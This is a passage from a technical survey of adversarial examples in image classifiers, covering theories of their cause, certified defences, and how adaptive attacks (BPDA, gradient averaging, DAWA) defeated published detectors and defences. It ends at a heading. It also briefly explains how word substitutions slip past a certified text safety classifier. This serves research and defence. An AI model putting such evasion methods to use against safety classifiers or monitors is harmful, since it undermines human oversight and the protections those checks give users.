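Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the faint patterns are real evidence about what a picture shows. They call any number $f(x)$ computed from a picture a feature. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

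$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A faint texture common in photographs of cats could meet the first condition and fail the second, but training for accuracy still rewards a network for using it.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such features:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
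2. For each training picture they picked a class at random, say "cat" for a picture of a dog, and computed a small change that made the classifier answer "cat".
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
4. They trained a new classifier on these altered pictures and wrong-looking labels alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

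The second classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the second should have scored about 10%, the result of guessing among ten classes. In a harder version, a fixed rule chose the new labels instead of chance, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". A classifier that relied on the visible content would then have called real dogs cats, but the one trained on this data still got 43.7% right. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

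Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

Some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that traces of these features leak into the randomly relabelled pictures and account for a small amount of accuracy. This objection applies less to the fixed-rule version, because there the robust features count against the right answer. A bigger limitation is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer, and a classifier trained on them learned little. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and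 describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. A developer who stopped a network from using fragile features would therefore still have to deal with the bugs.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) examine whether superposition makes networks vulnerable. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In toy models, altering the amount of superposition altered robustness, and adversarial training altered superposition. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. It therefore remains unclear whether superposition makes a full-sized network vulnerable or merely declines when something else makes the network robust.

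### The geometry of many dimensions

Other theories start from the number of dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced pictures with a problem they could analyse exactly. A network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along the surface of their own sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

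The failures here were valid points on the sphere, although some researchers had suspected that networks fail only on inputs unlike any real data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also cites a 2019 study by Stutz and others that found adversarial examples among realistic inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, $n$ the number of dimensions and $d$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then, approximately,

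$$d \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, because 99% of values lie below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A classifier with a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions therefore has errors within about 2.33 / 22.4 = 0.10 of a typical point. This holds even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, because almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, and a cap that holds 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator. To double the distance, the developers would have to cut the error rate to about 1.6 in a million.

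The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues gave unlimited data to a simpler network whose form suited the problem, and it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method based on the distances between points that comes close to perfection with a modest amount of data. The theory fits real pictures less well. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that would cover 1% of handwritten digits and still lie 6.59 away from a typical digit. An actual network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, about five times closer than its error rate required, so geometry can't fully explain why the errors were so close.

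Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for pictures whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible pictures. A random picture from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$ (the square root of the sum of squared changes), with a probability of at least

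$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U$ measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if all possible pictures are equally likely. With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is at least 99.97%. That would be a serious problem, because 1 is a small distance in the space of CIFAR-10 pictures, whose opposite corners are about 55 apart. But pictures are far more concentrated than this. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture could vary over only half its range. Then $U$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\epsilon$ reached about 18. A change of that size is not small, since it is equivalent to changing every value by a third of the full range.

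Shafahi and colleagues' own experiments suggest that high dimension is not what makes classifiers easy to fool. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the unavoidable weakness stays the same relative to the size of the picture. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, whether or not training had included adversarial examples. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. They also note that a classifier allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid the theorem, although an attacker could then push genuine inputs into the "don't know" region.

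Recent work continues the geometric approach but has not settled whether it explains adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to the networks themselves, before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also looks for the cause in the network's design. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the geometric arguments to attacks that aim for a chosen wrong answer, but in its experiments, key assumptions of the existing theory did not hold. It concludes that geometry alone may not be enough. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes that the relevant dimension is that of the set of inputs a network accepts as, say, a cat. On this view, the set extends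 in far too many directions, and robustness would require shrinking it.

### How much data robust learning needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be very hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that in a simple model, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. The model had two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, ordinary learning in this model needs a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows with the square root of the dimension, which is the number of values in each example. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so by this rule robust learning would need seven times as many examples.

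Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case. Suppose each example consists of 26 large values, each +1 or −1, and one tiny value. A fixed but arbitrary table assigns each of the 67 million combinations of large values to one of two classes, and the sign of the tiny value also gives the class. A classifier that reads only the tiny value is always right and needs almost no training data, but an attacker can erase that value with a tiny change. A robust classifier must use the large values instead. Looking them up in the table would give a perfect robust classifier, but a million training examples reveal at most 1.5% of the table. A robust classifier trained on them can only guess the rest, so it is right less than 51% of the time.

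Real pictures resemble this construction in some respects. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation. They discarded the first 512, which contained 98% of the variation, and an ordinary network trained on the rest still classified about 85% of test pictures correctly. The last 1,024 components contained only 0.02% of the variation, yet a network trained on them alone reached 39%. These low-variation directions are good candidates for the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues, and a boundary could also tilt along them unnoticed.

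Prach and Lampert also tested other suspected causes. The robust networks had enough capacity, since they could fit the training pictures almost perfectly, and one design reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy when trained for that instead. Each doubling of the training set raised provably robust accuracy by about five percentage points, whereas extra computation alone helped much less. This result supports the data explanation better than the abstract theorem does, though it doesn't show how far the trend continues. Prach and Lampert cite a 2024 estimate, for a different measure of distance, that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with existing methods would take far more computation than training a recent large language model.

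### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, claimed that robustness and accuracy can conflict, and proved it for a simple setting. In a made-up example, one clue gives the right class 95% of the time and an attacker can't alter it. There are also 10,000 faint clues, each shifted by 0.03 towards the right class, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Their sum is shifted by 300, with noise of 100, and is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changes each faint clue by 0.06 reverses the shift, making the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first clue stays 95% accurate under this attack, but gives up the higher accuracy that the faint clues provide when there is no attack.

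*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones could be fooled by smaller changes to an image. On one of its fitted curves, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the change an attacker needs. But a correlation among existing networks doesn't prove that every accurate network must be easy to fool.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replied that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to picture classification. It measured the distances between pictures of different classes in standard collections and found the classes well separated. If every cat picture is more than two budgets away from every dog picture, a classifier can label everything within one budget of a cat "cat" and everything within one budget of a dog "dog" without contradiction. The measurements cover only the pictures in those collections,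 so closer pairs may exist, but the paper argues that they must be rare because the test sets contain none. Prach and Lampert note that human vision supports the same conclusion, because people are both accurate and hard to fool with small changes.

The reply shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find one. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) describes a construction by Degwekar and others in which finding it is practically impossible. The first bit of each input states the class openly, and the other bits contain the class in encrypted form, with enough redundancy to survive some alterations. Anyone with the key can classify robustly, but without it no feasible amount of computation will find a robust classifier. Reading the first bit gives perfect accuracy only until an attacker flips it. The classes of pictures probably aren't encrypted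 like this, but the example shows that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Guarantees from random noise

Some defences come with a proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer on a given input. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have such a proof. This is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, whereas an attack can only give an upper bound.

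Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard method for large networks. It replaces the classifier's answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that every value in the picture receives a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Certification works as follows:

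1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most frequent answer.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often that answer comes up.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound $p$ on the probability of the answer, with at most a 0.1% risk that the true probability is lower.
4. If $p$ is one half or less, decline to answer. Otherwise return the answer together with the radius $R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$.

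No change with an L2 size below $R$ can alter the result of the vote. The proof compares two clouds of noisy pictures, one around the original $x$ and one around the altered picture $x + \delta$. If $\delta$ is small, the clouds largely overlap, so the answers can't differ much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes in the move from one cloud to the other. It is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to $\delta$, and even there the probability of the original answer is still

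$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument does not depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size. The bound is also the best possible without more information about the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same votes would give a different answer.

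If $\sigma = 0.5$ on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound $p$ is 0.99 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by 0.003 of the range, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

An attacker may prefer to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. Altering one pixel by half the range in all three colour channels is a change of $\sqrt{3 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$. The guarantee covers this, but not the change of 1.22 from altering two pixels this way. A printed patch that altered 3,000 pixels this way, about 6% of the picture, would be a change of $\sqrt{9000 \times 0.5^2} \approx 47$, about 40 times the radius.

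More votes would not close that gap. Even if all 100,000 agree, $p$ is only about 0.99993 and the radius 3.8 times $\sigma$. To certify a change of 47, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 12, twelve times the whole range from black to white, and no picture would be recognisable in it. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show how quickly the guarantee runs out at realistic noise levels. They chose the best noise level for each radius:

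| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certification took 110 seconds per picture. Prediction without certification, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds, but with so few votes the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time, and an attacker can make it decline more often. The network also has to work on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. A later approach cleans the pictures before classification with a diffusion model, a program that has learned to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) presents a method meant to correct the mismatch between the cleaned pictures and the ones the classifier learned from.

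### Guarantees from calculated bounds

Bound propagation starts with the range that each input value can take within the budget. It then calculates, layer by layer and without random votes, the range that each later number in the network can take. If input $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and input $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2a - b$ must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the right class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

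The ranges tend to grow wider than they should. Suppose two numbers in the network both equal $a$, whose range is 0.2 wide, and a later layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that tracks each range separately gives −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width accumulates over many layers until the method can't certify inputs that are safe. Exact methods avoid this problem, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and no bound-propagation method had yet proved feasible on ImageNet.

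Developers can also build the guarantee into the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so a small change to the picture causes at most an equally small change in the list of scores. If the top score leads the next by 0.3, no change smaller than $0.3/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.21$ can alter which class scores highest. The check needs only the scores from an ordinary prediction. With such a network, Prach and Lampert certified 61.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, a result they call competitive. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size alters each value by only about 0.0025 of its range.

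*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims far higher figures. It measures changes by L1 distance, the sum of the changes to all values, so turning one white pixel black in all three channels counts as 3. At a radius of 3, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. At a radius of 0.5, the figures are 86.1% and 69.8%. The method gains speed by treating the network as linear around each picture and calculating the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't need this approximation, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that networks are least linear in adversarial directions. Unless the new proof also limits the approximation's error, its percentages are not certificates in the same sense as the older ones.

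### What a proof covers

A certificate applies to one classifier, one input, one measure of distance and one radius. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns against equating certification with security. Suppose the bank certifies its face login's answer for a customer's photograph with the radius of 1.16 from the example above. If she switches on a lamp that brightens every pixel value by 5% of the range, the picture changes by about 19 in the same measure, so the guarantee doesn't cover her new photograph. It also doesn't cover any photograph of a thief in a silicone mask.

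Running the certification again on the thief's picture wouldn't help the bank, because the vote establishes that the answer is stable but doesn't test whether it is right. If the mask fools the classifier under nearly all the noise, the thief's picture receives a large radius, and the certificate then guarantees that small changes to the picture will not cause the bank to reject him.

Researchers have extended smoothing beyond small pixel changes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists guarantees against changes to a few values, against rotation and shifting, and against some broader transformations of a picture's content. A single angle defines a rotation mathematically, but a mask has no comparable description because its effect on the picture depends on the material, the wearer, the lighting and the camera. A proof would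 need to define the whole set of possible results before it could cover them.

For text, a defender could certify that a safety classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker replaces any two words of a 20-word request. This guarantee does not cover a paraphrase that replaces fifteen words, even though the request still asks for the same thing. It also covers some edits that should change the answer. If the defender has certified the classifier's "harmless" verdict on a question about how to prevent a gas leak, the classifier must also label the question harmless when someone replaces "prevent" with "cause".

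## Published defences tested again by informed attackers

Most published defences against adversarial examples come without a proof of robustness. Their developers attack the finished defence and report how much accuracy is left, so the people who want the defence to succeed also choose the attack. Other researchers have repeated such tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They keep to the developers' perturbation budget, so a successful attack refutes the developers' own claim. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 defences this way and at least partly defeated 30 of them.

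### Detectors of altered pictures

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed detecting adversarial examples and rejecting them, instead of classifying them correctly. Some detectors were neural networks trained to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones, and others relied on statistical tests or on blurring the picture. Carlini and Wagner tested them against three attackers: one who didn't know a detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how the developers had trained it but had to build a copy from other data.

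Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the uninformed attacker, who only used a stronger standard attack. Against the fully informed attacker, five of the ten added no protection and three added very little. The other two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One detector, by Gong and others, caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An informed attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector at once, so Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". If $Z_j$ is the classifier's raw score for class $j$, and $D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it raises the alarm, the extra class gets the score

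$$(D + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_j$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If $D = 0.5$, the extra class scores 12 and wins, so the system rejects the picture. If $D = -0.5$, the extra class scores 4 and the system accepts the picture. An attacker can then use the usual search to look for a small change that makes the chosen wrong class outscore all the others, including the extra one. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Apparently the detector had learned to recognise the output of one attack, which the attacker could avoid producing. Carlini and Wagner add that using the most obvious loss function often made a detector seem far more robust than it was.

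*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on a combination of detectors and on feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's answers on a picture and on simplified copies of it. Small changes to the pictures defeated all of these defences, and the combinations were not much harder to defeat than their parts.

### Defences that hide the gradient

In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted nine defences whose developers argued but did not prove that they withstood a white-box attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven depended on gradient masking. The classifier still made errors within the budget, but the gradient an attacker would follow to find them was missing, misleading or random.

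Rounding shows how this happens. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest ten in the hope of wiping out small changes, and the classifier behind it calls a pixel dark if the rounded value $r$ is below 125. Its score for "dark" is $s = 125 - r$. A pixel $x$ of 124 becomes 120 and scores 5. If the attacker raises it slightly, to 124.1, it still becomes 120 and still scores 5, so the gradient is zero:

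$$\frac{ds}{dx} = \frac{ds}{dr} \cdot \frac{dr}{dx} = (-1) \cdot 0 = 0$$

The gradient is zero everywhere except at the points where the rounding jumps. Projected gradient descent follows the gradient, so it never leaves 124. But at 126 the pixel becomes 130, the score is −5 and the answer is wrong. A tester who allowed changes of up to 8 would report that the defence held, although a change of 2 is enough to cause an error.

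Athalye and colleagues repair the attack with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces only the factor that causes the trouble. The attacker still runs the picture through the real defence, including rounding, to get the score. When he computes the gradient, he pretends that rounding returns its input unchanged, which is nearly true, and sets $dr/dx = 1$. The gradient becomes −1, so he knows that raising the pixel lowers the score for "dark". One step of 2 raises the pixel to 126, and the real defence then gives the wrong answer. In a full picture the substitute gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors largely average out. Attacks that also used the substitute to compute the score worked far less well, and against one defence they didn't work at all.

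Randomness also hides the gradient. One of the nine defences randomly resized each picture and added a random border, so a gradient computed for one size and position was of little use for the next. Its developers had called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random draws at each step of the attack.

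| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Turning each pixel into a row of ones and zeros (thermometer encoding) | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture from patches of clean pictures, and similar changes | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

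PixelDefend is a type of defence called purification. A generative model trained on ordinary pictures replaces the input with a more probable picture close to it, and the classifier receives only the replacement. The developers had dismissed an attack on the whole system because the cleaning takes so many steps that gradients computed through all of them shrink towards zero. But a cleaned picture closely resembles the original, so the attacker can again compute gradients as if the cleaning changed nothing.

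Defense-GAN, another purifier, was the defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. It still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly under their attack. They had also found adversarial examples among the pictures that its generative model can produce. A perfect cleaner would return these pictures unchanged, and the classifier would get them wrong. The real cleaner changed them slightly, which spoiled many of the attacks, so a more accurate cleaner might have made the defence weaker. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which also clean a picture in many steps. A failed gradient attack on them is therefore weak evidence of resistance unless the tester has dealt with the gradient through all those steps.

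A tester can often notice masking without knowing its cause. An attack that takes many steps should never do worse than one that takes a single step, and an attacker who knows the parameters should never do worse than one who doesn't. Random guessing shouldn't find errors that a gradient search misses. Allowing larger changes to the pictures should produce more errors, and allowing unlimited changes should make every picture fail. The thermometer defence failed one of these checks in its developers' own paper, where examples computed on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack left it at 80%.

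### Defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks

Developers responded to these results by testing more defences against adaptive attacks before publication. Almost none of the defences in the 2017 re-test had been tested this way, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences, each built on a different idea, from three leading conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without fitting it to their own.

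One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture alter which values are kept, so the score jumps and the gradient at any single point is useless to an attacker. The developers intended this, and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture at each of 100 steps. This smoothed out the jumps to reveal the general slope, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better than that, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made the network much easier to fool.

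Another defence, The Odds are Odd, adds noise to a picture and checks whether the classifier's scores shift more than they would for an ordinary picture. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues worked out why it caught so many. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just across the decision boundary, where a little noise reverses the answer. Attacks that push for the largest error produce abnormally confident scores. Both leave a trace, but an attacker can avoid it by imitating an ordinary picture. They took an unaltered picture $x_t$ of another class and changed the attack picture $x'$ until the network's raw scores $z$ for the two nearly agreed:

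$$\text{minimise } \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered pictures. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them, although it rejects some ordinary pictures by mistake.

A third defence took hardly any effort to defeat. Its classifier drew random numbers each time it judged a picture, and when it saw unaltered pictures repeatedly, it misjudged them 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture until the classifier got it wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in twenty attempts is 64% at a 5% error rate and 88% at a 10% error rate.

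The 32 defences are not a random sample, so 30 out of 32 isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general, but the researchers didn't select them for being weak. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers, Athalye and colleagues took one conference's accepted papers, and Tramèr and colleagues published their results for all thirteen defences they had initially chosen. The developers of twelve of those thirteen acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other never replied. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three studies, so the record depends heavily on a few skilled people. This matters mainly for the defences that held, because a different attacker might have broken them. Anyone can check the successful attacks by running the public code and counting the wrong answers.

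### Adversarial training

The two defences that held in 2018 were adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues had given it, and a variant of it. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed the basic idea in 2014, which is to train the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

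$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

The program runs projected gradient descent on each picture in a batch to approximate the maximum inside the brackets, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. It repeats this with new examples as the network changes. If a picture of a cat has a loss of 0.1 unaltered and 3.0 after the worst change found, ordinary training has little loss left to reduce, while adversarial training tries to reduce the loss of 3.0. With seven attack steps per picture, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

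This defence has probably survived because the finished network has no rounding, randomness or separate detector to obscure its gradient. An attacker can therefore compute the true gradient, which makes a failed search stronger evidence of resistance. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Their claim was modest, since their network still misclassified about half of the attacked pictures. The variant's developers, who trained it partly on examples computed for another network, claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget where Mądry's network kept more than 70%.

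Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used to generate its training examples. The thermometer network had trained on examples from a weak attack and resisted little beyond that attack. Its 30% accuracy under attack was well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in many of the papers they read, where combining a new defence with adversarial training often gave a less robust network than adversarial training alone.

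### A standard attack and a public ranking

Designing an attack for every new defence takes expert time. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two of them, both called APGD, are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size and differ in the loss they use. The third searches for the smallest change that gives a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It changes square blocks of the picture at random and keeps the changes that bring the scores closer to an error, so it can find some of the errors that a masked gradient hides. AutoAttack's results still depend on how the attacks are programmed, since Cinà and colleagues found that APGD worked far worse in one software library than in another.

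RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses AutoAttack as its common test and replaces the result when somebody finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 its lists for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, included these networks, all tested with changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel value:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
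| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The second row is the best evidence that adversarial training works. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017 with twenty attack steps, and better attacks developed since then have lowered that figure by less than two percentage points. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen by nearly thirty points. The leading network also used adversarial training, with 300 million synthetic pictures, about 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. This agrees with the theory that robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning.

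Additions to adversarial training have a poorer record. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, takes a finished adversarially trained network and inserts a step that suppresses small variations in its internal values. AutoAttack at first gave the best CIFAR-10 version 75.28%, which would have put it at the top of the list. Then testers ran APGD with BPDA, the substitute-gradient method from 2018, and its accuracy fell to 73.10%. RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 list show the same pattern for three networks:

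| Original network | Robust accuracy before the addition | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, fourth place | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared, and the network was slightly less robust than before the step was inserted. The step had evidently made the gradient less useful to AutoAttack without removing the errors.

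### A defence that the standard attack misjudges

A standard test can also fail because it uses the wrong target. In 2024, Wang and others proposed a defence that gives every real class a partner called a dummy class. A network for ten kinds of object then has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". It learns to label ordinary images of cats "cat" and altered ones "dummy cat". In use, the software converts "dummy cat" to "cat", so both answers count as correct.

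AutoAttack tries to make any other class score higher than the true one. Suppose "cat" scores 5, "dummy cat" 4 and "dog" 1. The easiest way to beat "cat" is to raise "dummy cat", because the network has learned to classify altered cats that way. The attack therefore pushes the picture towards "dummy cat", which the software converts back to "cat". To cause a real error, the attack must make "dog" or another real class score higher than both "cat" and "dummy cat".

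Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the objective accordingly. With $z_y$ for the score of the true class and $z_{y'}$ for that of its partner, their attack increases a weighted sum of the losses for the two:

$$\alpha L_y + (1-\alpha) L_{y'}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(z_y - z_{y'})}}$$

The weight shifts to whichever of "cat" and "dummy cat" is ahead, so the attack pushes hardest against the answer that is currently preventing it from succeeding. With $c = 2$, a lead of 2 puts 98% of the weight on the leading answer.

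On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of one such defence fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under a new attack. A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42%, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drop is similar. Two other versions of the defence fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. The new attack needed at most 1,000 steps, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack, and a simple version of it beat AutoAttack's final result after three steps. The new attack came from studying how the defence works, and more computation on the old objective would probably not have found it.

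### What a place in the ranking is worth

The leading CIFAR-10 network still fails on more than a quarter of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a model that resisted 95% of attempts would not stop an attacker who tries several variants in private and uses one that works. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes fourteen has a better than even chance that at least one will succeed.

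The test pictures are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and the result applies to one budget. Cinà and colleagues warn that a comparison at one budget may not hold at another, and recommend plotting accuracy at every budget. Training against changes of up to 8 per pixel value gives only limited protection against other kinds of change, such as a large alteration to a few pixels. Zhang and colleagues count this among the method's main weaknesses, along with poor scaling to large models and a loss of ordinary accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 list, that loss is now about one percentage point between the leader and the ordinary network. The real loss is probably larger, because the ordinary network had none of the 300 million extra pictures.

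### Programs that break defences

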